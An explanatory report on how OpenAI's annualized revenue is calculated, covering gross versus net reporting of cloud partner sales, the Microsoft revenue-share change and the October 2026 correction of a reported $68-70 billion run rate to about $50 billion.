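# OpenAI's annualized revenue and the $18 billion gap reported in October 2026

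## What annualized revenue measures, and how partner sales are counted

On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Nine days earlier, news outlets had put the same measure at nearly $70 billion. The gap is $18 billion using the more exact earlier figure of $68 billion, or $20 billion using the rounded figure of $70 billion.

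Annualized revenue, or run rate, is the revenue of a short recent period scaled up to a year, such as one month's sales times twelve. Investors follow it as the clearest signal of demand at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. It suits young companies whose sales have grown far beyond those in last year's accounts. But it has no official definition. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, calls it an informal measurement and notes that it may be based on a quarter, a month or a single day.

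That choice matters for a growing company. For example, an invented firm sells $80 million in July, $100 million in August and $125 million in September, growing 25% a month. On the last day of September it takes in $4.6 million.

| Period used | Revenue in the period | Multiplied by | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter | $305 million | 4 | $1.22 billion |
| September | $125 million | 12 | $1.50 billion |
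| 30 September | $4.6 million | 365 | $1.68 billion |

Every row is calculated correctly, yet the highest figure exceeds the lowest by 38%. A shorter period reflects more of the recent growth but also more noise. A one-off order of $10 million on 30 September would add $40 million to the quarterly figure, $120 million to the monthly one and $3.65 billion to the daily one.

Annualized revenue equals the next twelve months' sales only if sales stay exactly level. The figures in the table don't measure the past year's sales either. If the invented firm had grown 25% a month all along, it would have sold about $580 million in the twelve months to September, well under half the lowest figure in the table.

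That $580 million corresponds to recognized revenue, which is the revenue a company books for a completed period under accounting rules, as in audited accounts. Anthropic is the only large AI lab for which outsiders can compare the two measures, because it published its accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. The technology analyst Evans (2026) gives Anthropic's annualized revenue as $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its recognized revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. For the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, according to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. The $9 billion was therefore about twice Anthropic's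 recognized revenue for 2025 and little more than a quarter of its recognized revenue for the next nine months.

Annualized revenue and recognized revenue roughly match when compared over the same period. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion during the second quarter of 2026, and Rijo gives its recognized revenue for that quarter as $11.555 billion. Multiplied by four, that is $46.2 billion, which is fair evidence that Anthropic's run rate had tracked real sales. OpenAI's run rate can't be checked this way because the company has not published quarterly accounts.

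The label ARR, for annual recurring revenue, also causes confusion. Strictly, ARR is the yearly value of subscriptions in force. If 1,000 customers have each signed up for $1,200 a year, ARR is $1.2 million, and it falls only when a customer cancels or moves to a cheaper plan. But journalists and analysts often use it loosely for annualized revenue. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, writes of OpenAI's "$70 billion ARR figure", and the data company PitchBook (2026) lists "$47 billion ARR" for Anthropic.

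Much of what the labs sell is not recurring in the strict sense. Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token, a small piece of text or other data that the model processes, so their bills rise and fall with use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments to buy computing power run for years. Before the filing appeared, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* listed the share of usage under contract among the things investors would want to know. A run rate built on usage may well hold up, since companies rarely remove software that works, but it depends on habit rather than the signed agreements behind strict ARR.

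### How each lab calculates its figure

OpenAI has not publicly explained its method and declined to describe it when Fortune asked, Forlini reports. The fullest account is Landymore's (2026) *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. According to Landymore, OpenAI takes the money from active subscriptions in a given period, such as a month or a quarter, and adds a yearly projection of customer usage based on recent data.

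The word "projection" could mean that OpenAI multiplies last month's usage by twelve, which gives an ordinary run rate, or that it extends a rising trend, which includes growth that has not happened yet. The length of the usage window is also unknown, as is the treatment of newer income such as advertising, which fits neither half of the formula well.

More is known about Anthropic's method, though the sourcing is thin. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to that person, Anthropic takes its last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage and multiplies by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. A hypothetical lab with $2 billion of usage sales in 28 days and $500 million of monthly subscriptions would report $26 billion plus $6 billion, or $32 billion.

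Using 13 is practical because thirteen blocks of 28 days make 364 days, almost exactly a year, and every block contains four of each weekday. An extra weekend in a month therefore can't lower a figure that depends on office work. Evans describes the method a little differently, applying the 28-day rule to everything. For subscriptions, the two versions differ by about 1%, too small a difference to matter.

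Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, citing The Information, says that OpenAI and Anthropic annualize recent sales in roughly similar ways. The available reporting suggests that the larger difference is in what they count as revenue.

### Gross and net: the $100 sale

Both labs sell some of the access to their models through cloud companies. A business that already rents computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can buy access to a model from the same supplier, on the same bill. The cloud company keeps a cut of these sales, which are called partner sales. Strauss and O'Reilly put the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through the three companies' cloud marketplaces at more than 40%.

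Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, explained to Axios the two ways of counting such a sale. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic's method, called gross reporting, allows it to record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI uses net reporting for certain partner sales, recording only the portion it keeps.

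McKenna's example covers only revenue. To extend it to profit, suppose the cloud company keeps $20 and the lab spends $50 on computing to serve the customer. Both numbers are invented.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's cut, as a cost | $20 | none |
| Computing cost | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |

Profit and cash are the same in both columns. The customer has paid $100, the cloud company has kept $20, and the lab has $30 left after its computing bill. The only difference is the cloud company's $20, which appears as a cost in one column and is left out of the other.

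The ratios investors rely on do change. Profit is 30% of revenue in the gross column and 37.5% in the net column, so gross reporting makes the lab look bigger but less profitable per dollar of sales. Gross margin can move the other way. It is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, so it leaves out sales and marketing, which is where Anthropic records the partner's cut, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If the lab in the example does the same, its gross margin is 50% under gross reporting and 37.5% under net. Gross reporting then gives the lab a higher gross margin and a lower operating margin, only because of how the $20 is recorded.

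Annualizing a month's revenue multiplies the dollar difference between gross and net reporting by 12. A lab with $100 million a month in partner sales, with the same 20% cut going to the partner, would add $1.2 billion to its annualized revenue under gross reporting and $960 million under net. An investor who values AI companies at a fixed multiple of revenue would pay 25% more for that business under gross reporting, although it earns the same amount either way.

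The starting figure for a growth rate, or base, must be counted the same way as the ending figure. Growth of 50% raises gross revenue from $100 to $150, or net revenue from $80 to $120. Someone who takes the gross $100 from one document and the net $120 from another will wrongly calculate growth of 20%.

An investor who wants to compare a lab on net reporting with one on gross reporting can ask for a gross-up: a restatement of the net figure as if partner sales had been counted gross. Only the partner sales need restating, since a direct sale has no cut to add back. If D stands for direct sales, N for the net revenue from partner sales, and c for the share of each partner sale that the cloud company keeps, then

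grossed-up revenue = D + N / (1 − c).

If a company has $30 billion of direct sales and $8 billion of net partner revenue, and partners keep 20% of what they sell, its reported $38 billion becomes $40 billion when the partners' cut is added back. Outsiders can rarely do this calculation because they seldom know the net partner revenue or the partners' cut. According to Mills, whose sources were familiar with the September figure, the $70 billion for OpenAI was an attempt at this calculation, made because investors wanted a number based on Anthropic's method.

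Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, found from the S-1 that Anthropic books its cloud-marketplace sales gross. Outsiders can only guess at the equivalent net figure because Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each cloud company or earns through each, as Strauss and O'Reilly complain.

### Principal or agent

A company cannot choose whether to report revenue gross or net. The rule is in Topic 606 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 606), the US revenue standard. It was written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). When two companies are involved in serving a customer, each must determine whether it is the principal or an agent. In Strategic Finance's summary, a principal provides the good or service, and an agent arranges for the other party to provide it. A principal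 reports gross revenue, while an agent reports net because it has earned only a fee.

The formal test is control. A company is a principal if it controls the good or service before the customer gets it, and an agent if it does not, as the Journal of Accountancy summarizes the rule. FASB spelled out what control means in a 2016 amendment, ASU 2016-08, which IAS Plus' *FASB issues ASU on principal-versus-agent considerations* (2016) quotes. Where another party is involved, a principal "obtains control of" one of the following:

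- a good or other asset from the other party, which it then transfers to the customer
- a right to a service that the other party will perform, so that it can direct that party to serve the customer on its behalf
- a good or service from the other party that it combines with others to make what the customer ordered

Control is harder to judge for a language model's answers than for physical goods, so the standard lists three indicators. The first is primary responsibility for fulfilling the promise to the customer, including the quality of what is delivered. The second is inventory risk, the danger of being stuck with goods or capacity that nobody buys. The third is discretion over the price. The auditor Hayes points out that FASB removed credit risk, the danger that the customer never pays, from the list.

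These indicators are evidence about control and do not replace it. Deloitte's *Revenue Recognition* describes how the new standard replaced the older US test of who bore the risks and rewards of a sale with a test of who controls the thing sold. A company that meets two of the three indicators therefore still has to show that it had control.

In the $100 sale, the lab looks like the principal if the customer's agreement is with the lab, the lab sets the price list, and the lab has to put things right when the model fails. The cloud company then looks like an agent earning a commission. The cloud company looks like the principal if it signs the customer, sets its own prices and offers the model as one of its own services, under its own guarantees. The lab then books only the $80 that the cloud company passes on. (One could argue that the lab is then a supplier to the cloud company rather than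 an agent, but its revenue is still $80.) Inventory risk is the least helpful test here because nobody keeps a stock of unsold answers. The nearest equivalent is probably computing capacity paid for in advance, and in a cloud sale either company could have paid for it.

McKenna interprets the labs' disagreement as a question of who really controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal in its partner sales, while OpenAI considers net revenue the more accurate figure.

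Both can be right. McKenna told Axios that companies "with the same business model" can come to different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and on the case their teams made to the SEC. Two labs may both sell through a cloud company but have quite different terms about who sets prices and who handles complaints. A press report that says only that they sell through the cloud won't show these differences. One lab can also be a principal in one partnership and an agent in another, since the test applies to each good or service separately. That may be why accounts of OpenAI's practice refer only to "certain" partner sales.

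Applying the standard also takes judgment. Deloitte's *FASB Clarifies the New Revenue Standard's Principal-Versus-Agent Guidance* recounts that FASB wrote the 2016 amendment because companies and auditors had told it they were struggling to apply the indicators and to settle the unit of account, meaning what exactly the company has sold. The second problem also arises when a model is sold through a cloud marketplace. The lab has a strong claim to control the product if it is the model's output, but a weaker one if it is a cloud service with security, storage and billing around a model. Reasonable accountants can disagree about which description fits before they consider any of the indicators.

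Mills reports that both labs comply with GAAP. Readers can now compare the claim about Anthropic with a public filing. The claim about OpenAI relies on reporting, though nothing known about the company's accounts contradicts it.

### What the SEC asks of listed companies

GAAP governs recognized revenue and does not define a run rate. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2020) sets out what the agency expects of listed companies that publish such measures. Management's discussion and analysis, or MD&A, is the part of an annual or quarterly report in which executives explain the results. Companies often include performance metrics there, such as subscriber numbers or sales per store, and annualized revenue would be another such metric.

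According to KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020), the SEC generally expects a company to define a metric clearly and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors, and how management uses it to run the business. A company that changes how it calculates a metric should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affected the number, if the change is material. A reader who saw $68 billion in one document and $50 billion in the next would have wanted that disclosure.

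Two further expectations limit how a company can use a flattering number. The SEC's release says that the metrics in the MD&A "should not deviate materially" from those that management uses to run the company, a line that a legal commentary on JD Supra highlights. A company must also add any information needed to keep a metric from being misleading. EY (2020) notes that this duty is older than the guidance, which interprets existing rules and creates no new ones.

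In correspondence reproduced on JD Supra, the staff followed up with News Corporation, which had cited measures such as broadcast subscribers and churn (the rate at which customers leave) on its earnings calls. They asked the company to discuss those measures in its MD&A, with figures for the earlier period, or to explain why it saw no need. The company agreed to add the earlier figures.

A grossed-up total would face a stricter rule. Under the SEC's guidance, as summarized in WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020), a company should first check whether an existing disclosure framework covers the metric and, if so, apply that framework in full. One framework covers financial measures that depart from GAAP. In interpretations updated in December 2022, the SEC's staff list gross revenue, where GAAP requires net, as an example of a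 measure that may mislead investors. A listed company that reports net revenue under GAAP but also publishes a grossed-up total could expect a comment letter from the staff.

None of this makes companies' metrics comparable, because each company still writes its own definition. Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to require AI developers to report token volumes, average prices and average production costs under common definitions, as oil and gas producers must do for their output.

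OpenAI is outside most of these rules for now. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires quarterly and annual reports from companies that list shares on an exchange, have registered a public offering, or have a large number of shareholders on record (the usual threshold is 2,000, not counting shares that employees received as pay). A private company that meets none of these conditions does not have to publish accounts, however large it is. It gives its investors the information their contracts require, and the public relies on leaks. Forlini observes that leaked figures from highly valued AI start-ups often rest on non-standard metrics instead of accepted accounting practice.

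A private company cannot legally invent revenue figures to sell shares, because the federal ban on securities fraud covers private sales as well as public ones. Evans made the same point about Anthropic before it listed, in response to people who suspected its revenue was made up. The ban applies to false and misleading statements, but it does not require a private company to publish its definition of annualized revenue or to announce that two figures in circulation use different methods. OpenAI filed a confidential draft of its own S-1 in June 2026, according to PitchBook. The SEC's staff can read the draft, but the public cannot until OpenAI files publicly, which it must do at least 15 days before it begins to market the shares.

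## OpenAI's reported revenue from 2024 to early September 2026

OpenAI's annualized revenue grew almost twelvefold between mid-2024 and mid-August 2026, from $3.4 billion to more than $40 billion. The company announced only some of the figures in between. It announced the $10 billion figure for June 2025, Paoli (2025) reported in *Mark Cuban says OpenAI ‘earned every penny’ of the $10 billion*. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar wrote in a January 2026 blog post that annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was taking in $2 billion a month, which Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* converts to $24 billion a year.

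The other figures are leaks, most of them to The Information, a subscription technology news site. 凤凰网's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026) reports that Bloomberg attributed the August figure to unnamed people and that OpenAI declined to comment on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* cites a person at the meeting who said Friar gave shareholders the same number that month.

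| Date | Annualized revenue | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $1.6 billion | Leak to The Information |
| Mid-2024 | $3.4 billion | Chief executive Sam Altman to staff, leaked to The Information |
| June 2025 | $10 billion | OpenAI, publicly |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | Two unnamed people, to The Information; OpenAI said "above $20 billion" |
| End of February 2026 | Above $25 billion | One unnamed person, to The Information |
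| March 2026 | About $24 billion | OpenAI, publicly, as $2 billion a month |
| Mid-August 2026 | Above $40 billion | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg; Friar to shareholders, leaked |

Rounding could explain the apparent dip in March. A company with $25 billion of annualized revenue takes in $2.08 billion in an average month, and most people would call that $2 billion. The leaked February figure could instead have been too high, since Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) notes that the agency could not verify it, but rounding is a simpler explanation.

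The August 2026 figure was about double the level at the end of 2025, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) correctly reports. The Next Web describes it as roughly double the level of a year earlier, which appears to be a mistake. In *An update on AI's most important number*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $13 billion in August 2025, so it roughly tripled over the year.

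In early 2026, OpenAI calculated its annualized revenue by multiplying its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, according to a person with direct knowledge of its finances cited in *Anthropic’s Revenue Math Comes Into Focus* (Muppidi, 2026). This method does not include the projection of customer usage that Landymore later described. Either the two descriptions conflict or OpenAI changed its method during the year.

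The totals did not always include the same kinds of revenue. The $3.4 billion reported in mid-2024 included OpenAI's share of Microsoft's sales through its cloud service, Azure, which made up just 5% of the total, according to The Information. The $10 billion reported in June 2025 covered ChatGPT for consumers and businesses and the programming interface through which developers use the models. It excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, according to an OpenAI spokesperson in a CNBC report that Willison quotes. This may explain why reports in June 2025 compared the $10 billion with about $5.5 billion for 2024, while Friar's blog post gave $6 billion for that year. Rounding could also explain the difference.

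### Comparison with recognized revenue

OpenAI's recognized revenue has also leaked, which allows a rough version of the check that Anthropic's published accounts make possible. *OpenAI’s First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025) gives revenue of around $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025, about 16% more than in all of 2024, which implies about $3.7 billion for 2024. Quartz (2026), citing audited documents, gives $13.07 billion for all of 2025, so the second half brought in about $8.8 billion. Revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026).

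| Period | Recognized revenue | Scaled up to a year | Annualized revenue near the start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | $8.8 billion | $17.5 billion | $10 billion and $21.4 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $22.8 billion | $21.4 billion and $24 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $26.8 billion | $24 billion and no reported figure |

OpenAI's annualized figures look sound up to March 2026, because recognized revenue did not fall short of the run rate, as it would have if the run rate had been inflated. Recognized revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was in the middle of the range, and for the second half of 2025 it was slightly above the midpoint of $15.7 billion. The Microsoft licensing revenue and one-time deals that OpenAI left out of its June 2025 figure could explain the small excess.

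OpenAI's second quarter disappointed shareholders. Its revenue rose 18% from the first quarter while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Anthropic's revenue for the same three months was $11.5 billion, a figure also given in Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Anthropic had told prospective investors that this was up from $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $787 million a year earlier, Fortune (2026) reported, citing documents seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic reports partner sales gross and OpenAI reports some of them net, but the difference is too small to put OpenAI ahead. Even if it were a tenth lower, Anthropic's revenue for the quarter would exceed $10 billion.

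OpenAI's second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $27 billion, a third below the $40 billion that Bloomberg reported for mid-August. Some difference is normal for a growing company, since the $27 billion reflects revenue around mid-May, three months before the August figure. Anthropic's figures show a similar difference. Its second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $46 billion, and its annualized revenue at the end of July was $65 billion.

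But Anthropic had more than doubled its revenue in a single quarter, while OpenAI's had grown by 18%. Another three months at 18% would have taken OpenAI from $27 billion to a little under $32 billion. The remaining $8 billion or more must come from much faster growth in July and August, or from something included in the August figure but not in the second-quarter accounts.

### What Friar said about July

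On 29 July, Friar told employees that July's annualized recurring revenue was already higher than the second quarter's total, and that Q2 "was no slouch," according to Quartz, which relies on a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed. She and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, credited the acceleration to the GPT-5.6 models, the coding tool Codex and the business agent ChatGPT Work.

The remark is hard to interpret as reported, but the sensible reading is that OpenAI added more annualized revenue in July than it had from April to June. It can't mean that OpenAI sold more in July than in the whole second quarter, because that would be over $6.7 billion in one month, or $80 billion a year, twice the figure Friar gave shareholders in August. Nor can she have meant to compare July's annualized revenue with the quarter's actual revenue, because a yearly figure will exceed a quarterly one even at a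 shrinking company.

In *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 赵 correctly read Friar's remark about growth this way but applied it to a base that was much too large, so the resulting figure was far too high. 赵 started with an estimate that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen from $25 billion to $42 billion during the second quarter, added another $17 billion for July, and concluded that it was close to $60 billion. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported a little over $40 billion.

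OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that annualized revenue had jumped more than 20% in July, according to Benzinga. On 19 August, Friar showed staff a slide on which annualized revenue was up 35% since the start of the third quarter, according to 龙's *业绩暴雷后紧急“灭火”，OpenAI CFO全员会表态：Q3 ARR已增35%，2027年或更早上市*, which cites CNBC. At a Goldman Sachs conference in September, she repeated the 20% figure for July and said sales to businesses had grown 32%, according to 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, which also cites CNBC.

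These percentages make it possible to estimate the levels that OpenAI did not give:

- **End of June:** about $29 billion. This is the second quarter's $26.8 billion plus half a quarter's growth at the 18% rate.
- **End of July:** about $35 billion, after growth of 20%.
- **19 August:** about $39 billion, after growth of 35% since the end of June.

The last estimate is close to the reported $40 billion. The estimates also fit the sensible reading of Friar's July remark. By these estimates, OpenAI added about $6 billion of annualized revenue in July, compared with roughly $5 billion in the second quarter, when annualized revenue rose from about $24 billion to $29 billion.

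The acceleration OpenAI described is large enough to explain most of the difference between the second-quarter accounts and the August figure. But the growth rates all came from OpenAI's executives, and no third-quarter accounts have appeared to check them against. The executives gave these rates in public, while the revenue they applied to reached outsiders only through leaks, so anyone who wanted a current dollar figure had to supply the base themselves.

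### The two payments between OpenAI and Microsoft

The August figure also included money that OpenAI no longer received. Until April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft, its early backer and main cloud supplier, each paid the other a share of revenue.

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, from Where's Your Ed At, reports the same percentage from leaked documents. According to Muppidi, OpenAI counts its sales before Microsoft takes its share, so the payment doesn't affect OpenAI's reported revenue.

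Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of what Azure customers spent on OpenAI's models. OpenAI counted only that 20% as revenue because it regarded Microsoft as the principal in these sales. A person with knowledge of the relationship told Muppidi that Microsoft directly controlled the Azure service and had exclusive rights to use OpenAI's technology.

In a joint statement on 27 April 2026, the companies announced that they had changed the arrangement. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* carry the same terms:

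- Microsoft "will no longer pay a revenue share to OpenAI".
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft through 2030, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total.
- Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company.

The statement does not give the percentage, the size of the cap or the date Microsoft's payments stopped. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for no longer having to share what it earns from reselling them.

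The table shows the effect on OpenAI's revenue when a customer spends $100.

| What the customer buys | OpenAI's revenue before the change | OpenAI's revenue after it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or model access, directly from OpenAI | $100 | $100 |
| An OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure | $20 | $0 |

On the direct sale OpenAI also owes Microsoft $20, or less once it reaches the cap, and records that as a cost.

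Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to Reuters' analysis, so it keeps about $84 of a $100 sale. Under its terms with Microsoft, OpenAI kept $20, so each dollar of Azure revenue in its accounts represented five dollars of spending by Microsoft's customers. In mid-2024, for example, the 5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue that came from Azure was $170 million, which represented $850 million in sales if the 20% share already applied. Muppidi wrote in March 2026 that The Information could not calculate how much the net method lowered OpenAI's revenue, and no one has published the numbers since.

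The agreement made sales through Amazon and Google possible, but it did not settle how OpenAI would count them. In March, Muppidi had described the treatment of sales through Amazon as unclear. By October, Reuters reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, unlike Anthropic's, did not include sales through the two companies' clouds.

### What the $40 billion contained

The Information was one of the outlets that reported the $40 billion figure in August. A person with knowledge of the figure later told the site that it included the revenue OpenAI used to receive from Microsoft's Azure sales, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. OpenAI had stopped receiving that revenue around April.

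If that is right, the August figure was not just four weeks of revenue times 13. Money that stopped arriving in April can't be part of August's receipts, so someone must have added it. OpenAI may have wanted a figure it could compare with those from before the agreement, since dropping a source of revenue partway through the year makes growth look slower than it was. This is a guess, and any explanation the source gave has not come out. It would still be an odd reversal, because in June 2025 OpenAI left Microsoft's licensing revenue out of its headline figure while it was still receiving the payments.

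The amount is unknown too. If Azure still supplied 5% of annualized revenue, as in mid-2024, it would account for about $2 billion, and OpenAI's actual run rate in mid-August would have been nearer $38 billion. But the share could have risen or fallen a lot in two years. The $39 billion estimate based on second-quarter accounts, which can include at most a few weeks of Azure payments, suggests that the added revenue was small. However, that estimate assumes steady growth within the quarter, and a different pattern could easily shift it by a billion dollars or two.

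The missing Azure revenue therefore matters more for its effect on comparisons than for its size. The second-quarter accounts and the August run rate measured slightly different businesses, and investors who heard both numbers in August had no way to know that.

### $65 billion against $40 billion

By then, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in annualized revenue as well. In April 2026 it announced annualized revenue of $30 billion, a week after OpenAI gave its figure of $2 billion a month. Peers, in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, complained that investors needed proper accounts instead of monthly and annualized totals. Anthropic's figure passed $65 billion in July, according to Reuters. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) and other outlets spread Bloomberg's report of it widely in mid-August, within days of the $40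 billion figure for OpenAI.

By early September, reports were giving the two companies' figures side by side, with a gap of $25 billion. Axios asked a source familiar with Anthropic's finances how much of the gap came from accounting, and the source said that net reporting would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 6% to 10%. Anthropic would still have been roughly $19 billion to $21 billion ahead.

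Reuters' analysis supports that range. Reuters found that cloud partners accounted for half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and 16% of half is 8%. Strauss and O'Reilly put the share at just over 40%, which would make the reduction between 6% and 7%. Accounting therefore explains at most about a quarter of the difference between the two labs.

Even the adjusted comparison understated Anthropic's lead. You and Bye date Anthropic's $65 billion to the end of July, about two weeks before the figure for OpenAI. Anthropic had grown from $47 billion in May, so it had probably added a few billion dollars more by mid-August. OpenAI's $40 billion also included Azure revenue, which inflated the figure.

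Axios' source had converted Anthropic's figure to OpenAI's method. That conversion lowers the figure and requires only one percentage, which a person close to the company was willing to estimate. Investors wanted OpenAI's figure grossed up, which was much harder because that requires knowing how much customers spent in total on OpenAI's models through Azure and other clouds, and deciding whether to count Azure sales from which OpenAI no longer earned anything.

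## The $70 billion report of 29 September and the correction of 8 October

For about six weeks, the latest figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue was the $40 billion that Bloomberg had reported in August. On 29 September, Axios published *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which reported that annualized revenue had grown more than 70% since the beginning of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. Revenue from businesses had more than doubled over the same period, and OpenAI had added more consumer revenue in the quarter than in all of 2025. Mills attributed the numbers to "sources familiar with the financials" and cautioned that Axios could not immediately learn about OpenAI's expenses.

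The article described the $70 billion as OpenAI's revenue and did not mention partner sales. It compared this with Anthropic's $65 billion, but noted that the Anthropic figure was from July and that the company had kept growing. The two companies had been about $25 billion apart in August, so OpenAI now seemed to have made up most of the difference.

Earlier figures already gave reason to doubt the report. If annualized revenue had grown more than 70% to almost $70 billion, it was no more than about $41 billion at the start of July. But Bloomberg had reported roughly that level in mid-August, at about the time Friar told staff that annualized revenue had grown 35% since the start of the quarter. It could not have been about $41 billion both before and after that growth.

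Other outlets soon published the figure. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated to investors at an event that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion. This report added new evidence because it traced the figure to OpenAI itself. The Next Web published the figure on 1 October and credited Axios, as Dina later recounted, but its article added no new evidence.

### The Financial Times report and its confirmations

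The Financial Times published the lower figure on 8 October, while the US stock market was open. It cited documents that OpenAI's financial backers had received, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In them, OpenAI gave a run rate of nearly $50 billion for the end of September. The report helped send the Nasdaq down 1.25% that day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

Reuters confirmed the figure through one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI had told investors that annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion. *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差* (鲍, Wallstreetcn) reports that CNBC also checked the figure and found it accurate. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) gives what appears to be CNBC's account, in which an anonymous source said that company officials had provided the $50 billion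 figure during an investor presentation. Late in the evening, The Information also reported that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was approaching $50 billion.

Axios corrected its report shortly before 4 p.m. in New York. Mills wrote that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, about $20 billion less than Axios and others had reported. The article states the $50 billion figure as fact, without a source of its own. Axios used its own reporting to explain that the $70 billion had been a gross-up.

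These confirmations are good evidence that OpenAI gave investors a figure just under $50 billion, but weaker evidence that the figure is right, since they all trace back to what OpenAI told investors rather than to its books. The outlets may also have shared a source. Still, the $50 billion figure deserves more trust than the $70 billion one, because the Financial Times had documents, while Axios had relied on what people told it. A company raising money also takes a serious legal risk if it gives investors false revenue figures in writing, a risk that doesn't apply to someone passing an estimate to a reporter.

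### $68 billion or $70 billion

The $68 billion version of the earlier figure comes from CNBC. According to Hürriyet Daily News, a person familiar with the matter told the network that the earlier figure counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships. Wheatley's article, published the same evening, also uses $68 billion and links to CNBC's report of 8 October.

The $18 billion gap therefore comes from CNBC's figure, while most headlines used the $20 billion gap implied by Axios' rounded number. The two are consistent, since $68 billion is "almost $70 billion". The $18 billion figure is more precise, but it is a minimum because OpenAI's annualized revenue was still approaching $50 billion. If that revenue was $49 billion, the gap was $19 billion.

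Two accounts of the $68 billion figure contain errors. Wheatley writes that the media had widely reported it two months earlier, which would be early August, but the figure circulating then was $40 billion, and the higher one appeared only at the end of September. Hürriyet Daily News gives Nvidia as an example of the partners whose gross revenue the $68 billion included. Nvidia supplies the chips that AI labs run on, while Reuters and Axios both describe the partners as cloud companies that sell the labs' models.

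### Growth during the third quarter

Along with the $50 billion figure, OpenAI told investors that its run rate had grown 77% during the third quarter and that the run rate of its enterprise business had grown 107%, Wheatley reports. Both rates are consistent with the "more than 70%" in total and "more than 100%" for business revenue that Axios had published on 29 September, so the correction lowered the dollar figure but didn't change the growth rates.

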